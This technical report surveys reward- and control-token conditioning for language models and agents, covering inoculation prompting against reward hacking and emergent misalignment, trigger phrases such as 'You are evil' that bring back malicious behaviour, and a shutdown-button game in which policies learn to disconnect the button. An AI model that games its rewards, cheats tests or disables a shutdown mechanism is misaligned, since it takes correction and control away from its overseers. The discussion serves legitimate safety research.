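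$$\log \pi(c_1, x_1, c_2, x_2, \dots, c_n, x_n)$$

The control tokens are part of the sequence, so the model also learns to predict them. It might therefore produce a bad token halfway through a polite text and continue with rude text. The program prevents this by setting the probability of the bad token to zero during generation.

### Pretraining on marked text

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, used this recipe for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. Their models had 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, and each trained on 3.3 billion tokens. Earlier work had usually put one control token at the start of a document, but marking every sentence or line worked much better. They tried three tasks:

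- **Toxicity.** A classifier scores each sentence. A sentence counts as good if its probability of being toxic is below about 0.0006.
- **Private information.** A program looks for names, email addresses, phone numbers and similar details. A single find makes the sentence bad.
- **Code style.** A checker compares each line of Python with PEP8, the language's style guide. Any violation makes the line bad.

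They compared the tokens with standard pretraining and with four other uses of the same scores. *Filtering* drops whole documents with a poor average score and repeats the rest until the training budget runs out. *Unlikelihood* training lowers the probability of the text in bad segments. *Reward-weighted regression* imitates every segment but gives more weight to those with higher scores. *Advantage-weighted regression* weights them by estimated advantages instead.

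On toxicity, 4,096 samples from the standard model scored an average of 0.0141, and samples from the model with control tokens averaged 0.0011, about a thirteenth as much. Filtering was usually second best and did best on code style. The two weighted methods improved only slightly on standard pretraining. The same classifier labelled the training text and scored the output, so any mistake it makes consistently would not show up in these figures.

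Korbak and colleagues tested whether training a model to produce cleaner text made it worse at other things. They fine-tuned each model on eight tasks from GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. The table gives the average GLUE scores of the models trained for the first two tasks.

| Pretraining method | Toxicity | Private information |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Good and bad tokens | 71.4 | 72.5 |
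| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted | 58.2 | 70.1 |

Control tokens barely reduced performance here. They reduced it more on HumanEval, a programming test, where all the methods that used the scores fell further behind standard pretraining. With 100 attempts per problem, filtering closed that gap but control tokens did not. The models trained with control tokens also wrote slightly less varied text.

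### Prompts that leave the good examples behind

A prompt can make good continuations rare. If a text is insulting, few of its likely next sentences are polite, so the model has few examples of what the good token means at that point. This is the problem of rare returns, except that the prompt's writer can deliberately look for the rare cases.

Korbak and colleagues had another language model write such prompts over ten rounds, each building on the prompts that had worked best. The marked models still did much better on toxicity and private information, by up to a factor of ten on average. The most effective insult used as a prompt against the standard model led to an average toxicity of 0.96, compared with 0.16 for the most effective one against the marked model. But the attacks were still improving after ten rounds for every method.

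On private information, the marked model compares less favourably when judged by the worst single prompt. A list of five made-up email addresses led it to produce about one private detail per 17 characters, presumably by continuing the list. The worst prompt against the standard model produced one per 28. A list of addresses almost never continues with a clean sentence, so there were probably very few clean continuations for the good token to make more likely.

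### Tokens from the start or tokens added later

Developers usually train a model on unmarked text and correct its behaviour afterwards. To compare this with using control tokens from the start, Korbak and colleagues added the tokens to standard models partway through pretraining. Models trained with tokens from the start produced 1.3 pieces of private information per thousand characters, compared with 1.8 for those given tokens for the second half of pretraining and 2.3 for those given tokens for the last tenth. The model trained with tokens from the start took ten rounds of attacks to become as vulnerable as the fine-tuned model was after one.

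Part of the difference arises because the new tokens were absent from the model's earlier training. Both its behaviour and its general ability got worse for the first 100 million tokens of training after the new ones were introduced. Even so, a tenth of the training budget is a lot, since instruction tuning of large models often uses 1% or less.

The experiment shows that, for small models, adding labels early in training works better than adding them late, but not that it works better than reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual method for correcting a finished model. Korbak and colleagues tried fine-tuning with reinforcement learning but left it out of the comparison because they could not get competitive results.

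### Bins that move as the model improves

*Quark*, by Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), starts from a trained language model and adds the practice loop from the previous section. The model writes continuations for a set of prompts, and a scorer rates them. The program sorts everything written so far by score, divides it into five equal bins, and gives each bin its own token. The model trains on examples from all five bins, each preceded by its bin's token, and then writes a new batch with the top bin's token in front.

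The top token marks the highest-scoring texts, so the score it stands for rises as the model improves. Suppose the best fifth of the texts score above 0.8 in the first round. If the next batch mostly scores above 0.9, the cutoff rises, and a text that scored 0.82 drops into a lower bin. The token always refers to texts that the model has already written, so the model never has to extrapolate to an unseen score.

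A second term in the loss penalises the model for moving away from the original model's predictions:

$$\log p_\theta(y \mid x, r_k) - \beta \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid y_{<t}, x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid y_{<t}, x, r_k)\big)$$

Training maximises this quantity for a prompt x, a continuation y and the token r_k of y's bin. KL measures how much the new model p_θ differs from the original p₀ at each step, and β sets the weight of this penalty. Most versions of RLHF use a similar penalty.

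Lu and colleagues tested the method on a version of GPT-2, using harmless-looking prompts that often lead to offensive text. They generated 25 continuations for each prompt and counted the prompts with at least one toxic continuation. Their comparison includes PPO, the most common algorithm in RLHF. Perplexity measures how unlikely the text is under a larger model, so lower perplexity suggests more fluent writing.

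| Model | Toxic, familiar kind of prompt | Toxic, story prompts | Perplexity, familiar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 52.0% | 61.0% | 11.3 |
| PPO | 4.4% | 4.8% | 14.3 |
| Quark | 3.5% | 1.8% | 12.5 |

PPO achieves most of Quark's improvement over GPT-2. Human raters found no difference in toxicity between Quark and PPO on the familiar prompts, judging each less toxic in 12% of pairs. On the story prompts, they judged Quark less toxic in 15% of pairs and PPO in 8%. In a second test, the models had to continue negative text in a positive way. GPT-2 never succeeded, while PPO succeeded 43.1% of the time and Quark 46.6%.

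### Feedback in words and several scores at once

Chain of Hindsight (2023) writes the label in ordinary language rather than as a special token. A training example contains a prompt, a worse answer introduced by words such as "bad", and a better answer introduced by words such as "good". The model learns to predict the answers but not the feedback, and at run time the user supplies the positive wording. Because the better answer follows the worse one, the model can also learn what changed between them, which it could not learn from a single score.

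SteerLM (2023) conditions a language model on ratings for several qualities, such as helpfulness, humour and toxicity. People rate a set of replies, and a second model learns to predict these ratings and uses its predictions to label a larger dataset. The language model then trains on replies preceded by their ratings. Users of the same model can choose different ratings, such as high helpfulness and low humour for a serious answer, or high humour for a joke.

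Rewards-in-Context (2024) puts scores from several reward models into the prompt. Users state how much they care about each quality, and a formula converts these weights into requested scores. The method uses a formula because some qualities conflict. Leaving out harmful information may also mean leaving out something helpful, so a user who asked for the maximum score on both harmlessness and helpfulness might be requesting a reply that cannot exist.

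### Dialogue

Sodhi and colleagues compared return conditioning with its main alternatives on customer-service conversations. They first trained a small language model with 82 million parameters on human replies. This model then generated replies, and each received a reward of 1 if its meaning was close enough to that of the human reply by an automatic measure, and 0 otherwise. They then trained one new model on all the replies, each with a token for its reward, and another only on the replies with a reward of 1.

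The table shows the percentage of new replies that earned the reward. The two shares are the fractions of the scored data that the models used.

| Conversations | Original model | Good replies only, 20% | With reward token, 20% | Good replies only, 80% | With reward token, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail support | 27.6 | 28.1 | 29.9 | 30.7 | 32.1 |
| Travel bookings | 13.0 | 15.0 | 17.0 | 17.9 | 17.1 |
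| Film tickets | 44.6 | 43.1 | 43.6 | 45.3 | 46.0 |

The reward token helped most when data were scarce. With more data, the two methods performed almost equally well, as they had on the simulated robot arms. Using a larger language model narrowed the gap on retail support to 0.3 (33.4 against 33.1).

People also rated 100 replies on a scale of 1 to 3 for similarity to the human reply. The original model averaged 1.98, the model trained on good replies 2.27, and the model with the reward token 2.36. Sodhi and colleagues tested only the improvements over the original model for statistical significance, so the difference between 2.27 and 2.36 may be due to chance.

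PPO did worse than return conditioning on all three sets of conversations, scoring 27.4 against 31.4 on retail support, for example. Its average reward hardly changed during training, which suggests a problem with the baseline more than a weakness of reinforcement learning. Quark-style repeated sampling overtook the fixed dataset by the fifth round.

There is less evidence on value-based training. Sodhi and colleagues used a language version of implicit Q-learning only to choose among replies written by the original model, because it was better at judging replies than at writing them. On retail support, its choices earned the reward 28.5% of the time, compared with 25.7% for choices by the return-conditioned model. On film tickets, the rates were nearly equal, at 43.9% and 44.2%. These results fit the expectation that text offers little opportunity for stitching, but the two methods were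 never compared at writing replies.

### Tags for harm and tags for everything

Work from 2025 and 2026 still uses labels, but they mostly describe what a passage contains rather than a reward to obtain. Some labels mark behaviour that no user should request.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, inserted a tag for potentially unsafe content into harmful passages of the pretraining data. When the model generates text, their method compares several possible continuations and favors those that the tag is unlikely to follow. The method uses the tag as a prediction rather than a request, much as some robot methods use value estimates to check proposed actions.

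Maini and colleagues also trained their 1.7-billion-parameter model on filtered text, harmful material rewritten with explanations, and examples of refusals. All these methods together reduced the success rate of attacks from 38.8% to 8.4%, so the reduction cannot be credited to the tags alone. But they found that if a model learns to associate a tag with harmful content only during fine-tuning, later harmless fine-tuning easily breaks the association. This agrees with Korbak and colleagues on the value of starting early.

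*Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the good and bad tokens with 844 features of the upcoming text, taken from an interpretability tool that finds recurring patterns in another model's internal activity. Each feature can be present, absent or unspecified. During training, the program reads the features off the passage the model is about to predict, which is hindsight labelling with much more detailed labels. At run time, the model predicts the features of the next passage itself, and a user can override them.

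A simple case shows why a separate label might resist manipulation. Suppose that the training text comes from Wikipedia and Reddit, and let f stand for the source. A model without a label has to guess the source from the context:

$$p(x_t \mid \text{context}) = \sum_f p(x_t \mid \text{context}, f)\; p(f \mid \text{context})$$

Whoever writes the context controls the second factor, so a few chatty sentences can make the model write like a Reddit user. If the developer supplies f, that factor disappears. The context still affects the first factor, which is one reason prompts could bypass the good token.

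To strengthen the label's effect further, Castillo and colleagues process the features in a separate network that affects how the text is processed but is not affected by the text. They also splice together passages from different documents during training. Spliced context is of little use for predicting what comes next, so the model has to rely on the features, much as a robot policy trained on a varied log has to rely on its requested return.

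The 3-billion-parameter model was easier to steer than comparable open models that were steered with prompts or by changing their internal activity, and adversarial prompts had less effect on it. It could be steered about as well as a Qwen model of the same size, though it was trained on less than 5% as many tokens.

### Inoculation prompting

Developers sometimes want to train on examples that contain unwanted behaviour. A model may still learn useful programming from code that cheats to pass its tests, and removing every such example may be impossible. *Inoculation prompting* adds to each example an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour. After training, the developer removes the instruction, and the behaviour becomes much rarer.

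The instruction works like a bad token written in English, except that there is no good token for the developer to use afterwards. The developer hopes the model will tie the behaviour to the instruction rather than learn it as a general habit.

A likely reason this works is that the instruction leaves the model less to learn. Suppose a model would give a certain harmful answer with probability 0.01 by default and 0.6 when told to be harmful. The training loss for that answer is −log 0.01 ≈ 4.6 without the instruction and −log 0.6 ≈ 0.5 with it, so training with the instruction should change the parameters much less. Consistent with this, *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers et al., 2025) suggests trying several instructions on the model before training and choosing the one that brings out the behaviour most strongly.

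A second paper of the same name and year, by Tan and colleagues, shows that a prompt can still bring out the unwanted behavior after training. Fine-tuning on insecure code can make a model malicious in unrelated conversations. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models on such code with an instruction to be malicious and evil. The finished models behaved normally when given no instruction or when told to be helpful and harmless, but the instruction "You are evil" made them malicious. "You write insecure code" and even "You write secure code" had the same effect to some degree.

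The fine-tuning data never includes an ordinary prompt without the instruction, which is the request that matters most. Dymkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, therefore mix in clean examples under other prompts. These prompts are neutral, make unrelated statements, ask for the opposite behaviour, or quote the instruction and forbid it. This teaches the model to behave well on the prompts most likely to trigger the bad behaviour by mistake.

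Even with clean examples, a user can still type the instruction itself. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, therefore replace the English instruction with a new token that users cannot type. They first give the token its meaning by training only its vectors on about a thousand pairs of answers, one with the unwanted behaviour and one without. They then fine-tune the model with the token as the instruction and delete the token before release.

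They tested this on the open models Qwen, Gemma and OLMo, each with around 30 billion parameters. When Qwen was trained on reckless sports advice with an English instruction, typing that instruction made 32% of its answers to unrelated questions misaligned. When the new token replaced the instruction in training, only 0.1% were misaligned after a user typed the English. The next table shows Qwen's unwanted behaviour on four other tasks when a user types the English instruction or something close to it. The last row is an average score out of 100, and the others are percentages of answers.

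| Training data | Before training | No inoculation | English instruction | New token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming a performance measure | 12.0 | 30.4 | 14.7 | 1.6 |
| Code that cheats its tests | 31.5 | 96.1 | 75.6 | 29.7 |
| Agreeing with wrong answers | 51 | 73.2 | 50.3 | 61.5 |
| Harassing replies | 59 | 60.2 | 25.4 | 50.0 |

The new token helped with the first two kinds of behaviour but did worse than English on the other two. Qwen already followed the instruction about half the time on those two before any training, so hiding what it learned during training could not make it safe.

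Even where the method worked, the behaviour was still in the model. An attacker with access to the parameters could search for strings of text that brought it back. This search succeeded on Gemma, partly succeeded on OLMo and failed on Qwen. OLMo also lost some of the harmless behaviour that the data were meant to teach.

In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) taught the model the token before fine-tuning. They trained a 120-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens of documents about AI systems that misbehave in a "quarantine" mode and behave well outside it. They then fine-tuned the model on risky advice, with an instruction that it was in quarantine mode. Outside that mode, it gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model fine-tuned with the same instruction but not trained on the documents. Misalignment on other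 tests fell from 41% to 17%.

Africa and Holmes cite work suggesting that part of inoculation's effect comes from using any fixed prompt in training, because the model then ties everything it learns to that prompt. In this experiment, though, the prompt alone did not reduce misalignment. Plain inoculation prompting still did better than the documents, and the results did not carry over reliably to models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters.

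### Use beside reinforcement learning

According to Castillo and colleagues, a language model usually learns to predict text first, and developers then shape its behaviour with example conversations, reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback, or direct training on preferences between answers. Conditioning on a score has not replaced these later steps, and the best evidence for it comes from models far smaller than current ones.

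Korbak and colleagues note that Google's PaLM 2 (2023) had control tokens in only a fraction of its pretraining data and still got good results on toxicity. According to Africa and Holmes, Anthropic used inoculation prompting in high-risk parts of the training of Claude Opus 4.6, and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

Inoculation can also be used in reinforcement learning. If a model can succeed at a training task by cheating, the developer can state in the prompt that cheating is allowed in that task. The reward still makes cheating more likely, but the model learns to treat it as permitted in that setting. Africa and Holmes cite a case in which Anthropic used this method in its own training, and later work that found it gave only partial protection.

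### Scores and mixtures absent from the data

With a fixed set of control tokens, such as good and bad tokens or Quark's five bins, the highest request a user can make always refers to text that the model has seen. A numerical score lets the user ask for more reward than any training text received. *A library for safety research in conditioning on RLHF tasks*, a forum post that introduces a tool for experiments with reward conditioning, raises the possibility of asking for a score of 2 when no training text scored above 1.

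The tool turns the score into a vector with a linear function, as the Decision Transformer does. A score of 2 then gives a vector further along the same line than any in training. The post leaves open whether this would produce better text. Given the mixed results on robots and games, there is little reason to expect language models to improve by default.

Training examples become scarce much sooner when a prompt requests several attributes at once. If a tenth of replies are among the best for helpfulness, a tenth for brevity and a tenth for humour, and the three are independent, one reply in a thousand is among the best for all three. If the qualities conflict, there may be none. The model may then satisfy one request and neglect the others, or partly satisfy all three, and the training loss does not favour either outcome. With the 844 features of Castillo and colleagues, almost any combination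 a user picks will be absent from the training data, so their steering results depend on the network combining features that appeared separately in training.

The quarantine experiment directly tests a combination of style and safety that was missing from the fine-tuning data. O'Brien and colleagues also made versions of the risky advice in German, in capitals, in verse and in Shakespearean English. Every such example in the fine-tuning data was harmful and in quarantine mode, so the model never saw a safe answer there in the new style. Outside quarantine mode, it still kept some of the style while giving less harmful advice. It had partly separated style from harm, although prompts resembling the quarantine instruction still brought some of the harm back.

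## Whether reward becomes the policy's goal

Calling reward the "target" of these policies can mean three things. Reward can be an *input* that the policy's actions depend on. It can be the *training objective*, the quantity that the parameters are updated to increase. Or it can be a *goal*, meaning that the policy picks actions because they bring about the return, and would use new ways of doing so.

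A return-conditioned policy takes the requested return as an input. Its training objective is not to maximize reward, because training raises the probability of the recorded actions regardless of how much reward they led to. It is harder to say whether the return also becomes the policy's goal, and the debate about ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't settle this. Turner's claims about reward, quoted in the forum post *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)*, concern reward used to update the policy's parameters, not reward given to the policy as an input.

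### A test for each meaning

We can test whether reward is an input by keeping the state fixed and changing the requested reward. On square 1 of the corridor, the policy goes right when asked for 16 and nearly always goes left when asked for 2, so it passes. A Decision Transformer trained on data from a single mediocre policy may barely pass, because its actions hardly depend on the request.

One test of a method's training objective is whether training on one poor episode makes that episode's actions more or less likely. A policy-gradient method makes them less likely, while return conditioning makes them more likely when the policy is conditioned on the low return they earned. The return-conditioned loss therefore falls without any improvement in performance.

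Determining whether a policy has reward as its goal takes two tests, one of which is to request a low reward. An agent whose goal was as much reward as possible would collect 16 in the corridor even when the user asked for 2. The corridor policy collects 2, so it does not have that goal, but this test cannot rule out the goal of obtaining whatever amount the user requests. A high return after a low request is also ambiguous. The fine-tuned Online Decision Transformer earned a high return for nearly any request, but so would a policy that had learned only to copy experts. Joseph Bloom tested many requests for a similar reason, to confirm that the small model simulated episodes of varying quality and was not simply a good agent.

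The other test gives the policy a new route to the same return. Suppose that after training, the designer walls off square 4 and opens a hatch on square 1 that leads in one step to a prize worth 17. Taking the hatch returns 17 − 1 = 16. A policy whose goal is to obtain 16 should take the hatch, while one that only repeats the actions from earlier episodes with that return should walk right, into the wall.

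The second test is fair only if the policy can know that taking the hatch earns reward, for example from other corridors with hatches in the log. Otherwise, failing the test shows only that the policy didn't know about the reward. If the log came from people who look for shortcuts, a policy could also take the hatch by predicting what they would do. Taking it would be much stronger evidence of a goal if the policy had been trained on random walks.

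### The argument for a goal

One can argue that the requested return is a goal as follows:

1. The network represents the requested return.
2. Its actions change when the request changes.
3. As rewards arrive, the remaining request changes, and the actions adjust to it.
4. A system that represents an outcome, acts according to it and corrects for deviations is pursuing that outcome.
5. Therefore, the policy has the requested return as its goal.

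The first premise is true of any policy that uses its request, and Bloom's work on attention heads shows one way a network can use it. The premise also removes one of Turner's reasons for doubt. *Reward is not the optimization target* describes an agent that knows a button would reinforce its behaviour but has no motive to press it, because training strengthened its thoughts about rubbish and never any thoughts about reinforcement. A return-conditioned policy, by contrast, has learned all its actions in connection with a number for reward.

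The second premise holds for varied logs but not for some narrow ones. Even where it holds, the policy's dependence on the desired return may be shallow. Chen and colleagues compare the desired return to a prompt that selects which skill to query, and selecting a skill need not involve a goal.

The third premise overstates what the policy does. The subtraction of rewards happens outside the network and corrects only the number. Whether behaviour then moves back towards the original request depends on which behaviour accompanies the new number in the log. Tanaka and colleagues' simulated ant kept earning reward at about the same pace after its remaining request had fallen below zero.

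The fourth premise is the weakest. A thermostat represents a temperature, acts on that representation and corrects deviations, but if the boiler breaks, it will not find another way to heat the room. Finding new means is what separates having a goal from having a well-tuned response, and none of the first three premises addresses it.

A better argument starts from the reweighting identity, under which the policy favours actions more likely to lead to R. But the identity also weights each action by how often the data policy takes it, and it calculates the chance of getting R as if the data policy made all the later choices.

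Those two differences can outweigh the consequences. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* gives an example with two levers that succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505. The data policy pulls each lever half the time. The better lever produces 50.5% of the successes, so the policy conditioned on success pulls it 50.5% of the time. This raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005, which closes 1% of the gap to always pulling the better lever. An agent with the same data and success as its goal would always pull the better lever.

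### Resembling success or seeking it

Sam Marks and the pseudonymous writer Gwern argued about this in the comments on Marks's forum post *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*. The post is about agents that first learn to predict human play and then continue training on their own results. Asked for a high score, such an agent tries to play like a human who gets a high score. (Marks proposed the design partly for its safety.)

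They disagreed about what would happen if an agent discovered a way to cheat. Suppose the agent keeps its last 10,000 episodes and always requests a return in the top 5% of them. By chance, one episode exploits a flaw in the reward function and earns far more than any other. Marks argued that the agent would not suddenly start cheating. The top 5% contains 500 episodes, and only one of them exploits the flaw. A policy that always cheated when asked for a top return would predict the other 499 badly, so training should give cheating a probability of about 1 in 500.

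Gwern replied that one example could be enough. An agent that has learned a model of its environment can change its plans as soon as the model changes, as a mouse might after finding food once in a new arm of a maze. If returns had always been around 100 and then one episode earned 10,000, the agent should conclude that it had misjudged the range of returns. A "top 5%" return might now mean something close to 10,000.

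Marks answered that Gwern's argument wrongly assumed a policy that tries to maximise the probability of getting R when asked for R. The actual policy learns to imitate the behaviour in past episodes that got R. It also doesn't have to guess what the top 5% means, because a program calculates the cutoff from the stored returns, and one outlier in 10,000 barely changes it.

Marks is right about what training favours, and the identity implies the same. But the result depends on the return requested. If the user asks for 10,000, the cheating episode is the only example with that return, so cheating immediately becomes the best prediction. Procedures that request the record return or more, as the Online Decision Transformer does, lose most of the protection that Marks describes.

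Gwern also pointed out that cheating could help an agent hit a modest request. An honest strategy may overshoot or undershoot, whereas an agent with complete control of its reward can stop at exactly the right number. Suppose cheating always gives the requested return and honest play gives it 2% of the time. A policy that maximised the chance of that return would always cheat. But if cheating occurred in one episode out of 10,000, the identity puts the probability of cheating, given the requested return, at only about 0.5%.

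*Deep Reinforcement Learning* contrasts the Decision Transformer, which predicts only actions and has no built-in search, with the Trajectory Transformer, which also predicts future states and rewards and searches through possible futures before it acts. Gwern argued that larger models increasingly plan inside the network, without a separate search, and that a big enough one could write out a plan before acting. Language models now do this routinely. A person could also tell such a model about a route to reward that it had never seen, such as a hidden room in a game.

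Marks replied that a conditioned model containing a planner should plan to behave in the way typical of the requested reward, because only that lowers the training loss. This argument is convincing for requests and situations that the log covers. But a network that plans to resemble past successes and one that plans to obtain the return could have the same training loss and still act differently elsewhere, so we can't determine from Marks's argument which one training produced.

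### The shutdown game

Raymond Douglas's forum post *Predictive model agents are sort of corrigible* describes a cleaner case. ("Corrigible" describes an agent that does not resist correction or shutdown.) A player tries to get a high score in an Atari game. A supervisor has a shutdown button that sets the player's reward to 0 and ends the player's control of the game. The supervisor presses it with probability 1% in any given game. The player can disconnect the button without penalty while taking any other action.

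The best policy is to disconnect the button immediately, and Douglas expects ordinary reinforcement learning to find it. A return-conditioned policy instead imitates the successful players in its log. Suppose 0.1% of all players disconnect the button, and that disconnecting is unrelated to how well they play. In 100,000 games, 100 players disconnect it and 99,900 leave it connected. The supervisor shuts down 999 of the connected games, which leaves 98,901. If a tenth of the remaining players in each group reach a high score, 10 of the high scorers disconnected the button and about 9,890 did not. A policy asked for a high score therefore disconnects the button about 0.1% of the time.

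Now suppose the supervisor presses the button in 99.9% of games. In a million games, 1,000 players disconnect it. Of the 999,000 who don't, only 999 escape shutdown. The button is therefore disconnected in about half of the games that avoid shutdown. The same is true of the high-scoring games, so the policy now disconnects the button about 50% of the time.

In both versions, disconnecting has no downside and always improves the chance of a high score, so an agent whose goal was a high score would always disconnect. The return-conditioned policy disconnects only as often as successful players did. One reader of the post observed that such a policy rarely deals with rare threats but can learn to get past rare bottlenecks.

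The same reader objected that users will ask for scores higher than any in the log, and that a model which generalises well might realise that such a score requires disconnecting the button. The odds show when this could happen. If d is the share of players who disconnect the button and p is the chance of a press, then among games with a high score

$$\frac{P(\text{disconnected})}{P(\text{connected})} = \frac{d}{1-d} \times \frac{1}{1-p}$$

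If shutdown is equally likely in every game, requesting a higher score doesn't change the policy's behaviour, because both kinds of successful game become rarer by the same factor. Douglas made the point with another button, which 99% of players slap on their first turn even though it has a 1% chance of destroying them. If players win half the time whether or not they slap it, almost all winners slapped it, so a policy asked to win will slap it too.

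The objection becomes much stronger if high scores take longer to earn. The reader suggested a supervisor who might press the button at any step. Suppose the chance of a press is 1% per step, 0.1% of players disconnect the button on their first move, and nobody disconnects it later.

| Steps needed for the requested score | Connected games that survive | How often the policy disconnects the button |
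|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 0.27% |
| 300 | 4.9% | 2.0% |
| 700 | 0.088% | 53% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 96% |

In this version, a high enough request does bring the behaviour back, without any planning or generalisation. Few players last 1,000 steps with the button connected, so most players who lasted that long had disconnected it, and the request makes the policy imitate them.

For a score that no logged game reached, the formula gives no result and, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes, training does not constrain the policy. A network might continue the trend in the table and disconnect the button, or it might respond as it does to the highest scores in its training data. Douglas expected that the network would be unlikely to disconnect the button even then, because the action is rare, but he called the question at least partly empirical.

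Douglas also suggested lowering the sampling temperature, a setting that makes likely actions more likely and unlikely ones less so. This would help against small errors that add up over many steps. A network that wrongly gave disconnection a 0.1% chance at every step would disconnect the button in 63% of games lasting 1,000 steps. Halving the temperature squares the odds at each step, which would cut the 63% to about 0.1%. But it would make the problem worse in the last row of the table, raising 96% to 99.8%.

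### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

If the policy were choosing its actions in order to obtain a return, it would need to predict their consequences. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) explain in *Shaking the foundations* why a model trained on other agents' behaviour can mispredict them, however much data it has.

In the simplest example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. A model learns from records of the expert's choices and results, but the records leave out what the expert knew. In these records, opening either box always leads to a prize. When the model chooses for itself, it picks a box at random and then predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half.

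The error comes from the model treating its own choice as an observation. Seeing the expert open box 1 is good evidence that the prize is there, but the model's own choice to open box 1 is no evidence, because it did not depend on where the prize was. In causal inference terms, the model should treat its own action as an *intervention*, an event set from outside, and draw conclusions only from what happens next. Douglas and others call the mistake an *auto-suggestive delusion*. For example, a language model might guess that Maxwell wrote a certain paper, read its own guess back as part of the text, and then treat Maxwell's authorship as established.

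Ortega and colleagues show how the delusion can persist despite bad results. In their second example, the best of five levers gives a reward 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. An expert who knows which lever is best pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model pulls lever 3 and gets no reward. A failure is three times as likely if another lever is best, so the odds that lever 3 is best should fall to a third. But an expert is six times as likely to pull lever 3 if it is best. A model that counts its own pull as evidence multiplies the odds by 6 × 1/3 = 2, so it becomes more confident that lever 3 is best after the failure.

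Each version was run three times, for 20 pulls per run. The deluded version settled on the wrong lever in two of its runs, while the version that treated its actions as interventions came to favour the best lever in all three.

The request can cause the same problem, because it is also a choice that the model treats as evidence about the episode. Suppose half the levels of a game are easy, and players score 100 only on easy ones. A policy that is asked for 100 and cannot tell which kind of level it is on will play as if the level were easy. This is similar to the gambling on luck described earlier, except that the policy relies on a hidden fact being favorable rather than on a lucky event. Neither form of the problem arises if the observations reveal everything the expert knew, and Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible in many such domains.

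Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, tested the delusion on a padlock with 15 switches. The first ten switches have the same correct setting in every game, and the last five change at random. The training games came from experts who knew the whole code, so the lock always opened once they had set the last switches. A small transformer trained on these games learned to predict that the lock would also open after its own attempts.

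They then let the model play, labelled each game as a success or failure, and trained it further on those games. This made the model's expectations more accurate but hardly improved its play. Their measure of delusion, which compares the model's expectation that the lock is open with the true probability, fell from 1.39 to 0.18, while the share of locks the model opened rose from 16.3% to 17.1%. A model that had seen only random play opened 0.05% of locks, which suggests that nearly all of the skill came from imitating the experts.

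A reply in the discussion of *causal confusion as an argument against the scaling* suggests that larger models could partly avoid such mistakes. People learn most of what they know about cause and effect from reading rather than from their own experiments. A model might likewise infer from text what happens when a model like itself starts to act, and reinforcement learning on its own interactions would improve those guesses. The model would have to stop predicting its own actions as if an expert were choosing them.

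### Expecting to play badly later

The other failure that Douglas and colleagues describe, *predictor-policy incoherence*, concerns goals more directly and occurs without any hidden facts. The policy chooses its next action as if someone less competent would make the later choices.

In their example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart card in each of three rounds. Playing three diamonds always wins, so it is the best plan. If the first card is a heart, the player wins with probability one half, whatever the other cards are. All other sequences lose.

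The training data come from players who choose at random. They win a quarter of the time after a first diamond, because both later cards must also be diamonds, and half the time after a first heart. Two thirds of the winners therefore started with a heart, so a policy conditioned on winning also starts with a heart two thirds of the time. If it always started with a diamond, it would win every time, because it would then play the other two diamonds. Instead, its success rate is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3.

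The fifty-door example earlier in the report worked the same way, but the preference did no harm there. Here it reduces the policy's wins by a third. A larger network would not help, because two thirds is the correct proportion of hearts among the winners. An agent choosing the first card in order to win would take into account how it was going to play the second and third.

The problem disappears if the policy trains on its own successful games often enough. Its later play is better than the random players', so a first diamond now always leads to a win.

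| Policy | First card is a diamond | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Random players | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Conditioned on winning | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| After one retraining | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| After two | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| After three | 4/5 | 9/10 |

At first, conditioning on a win makes the best opening card less likely than it was among the random players. The odds of a diamond then double with each retraining. Douglas and colleagues prove that this process converges to an optimal policy in any finite environment, provided that the probabilities are exact and the starting policy takes every action at least occasionally. Štrupl and colleagues' loop could get stuck because it handled a mixture of requests, whereas here every request is for success.

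They tested the idea on noughts and crosses. A small Decision Transformer learned from all 255,168 possible games, then was asked to win against random opponents. They recorded 10,000 of its games, trained it on them, and repeated this once. A win counted as 1 and a draw as one half. When the model played first, its average score rose from 0.71 to 0.82 after the first round of retraining and to 0.83 after the second. When it played second, its score rose from 0.62 to 0.68 after the first round and stayed there after the second.

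The scores fit the theory, but the experiment does not isolate their cause. Douglas and colleagues also measured how far the request to win moved the model away from its usual play. When the model played first, this gap fell from 4.48 to 4.05, then rose to 4.63. The rise does not contradict the theorem, which implies only that the gap should vanish in the limit. Still, the higher scores could have come partly from something else, such as the model replacing lucky wins against careless opponents with more reliable ones.

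### How retraining narrows the difference

Retraining makes a policy better at getting what the user requested, but also removes the features that made the return look unlike a goal. A reader of Douglas's post on the shutdown game noticed that players who disconnect the button succeed slightly more often in each round, so they make up slightly more of the next round's examples.

Disconnecting protects the policy's score without penalty. The policy starts out doing it 0.1% of the time and ends up doing it nearly always. With a 1% chance of shutdown, each round multiplies the odds of disconnecting by 1/0.99, so the policy needs about 690 rounds to reach 50%. With a 99.9% chance of shutdown, it reaches 50% after one round and 99.9% after two.

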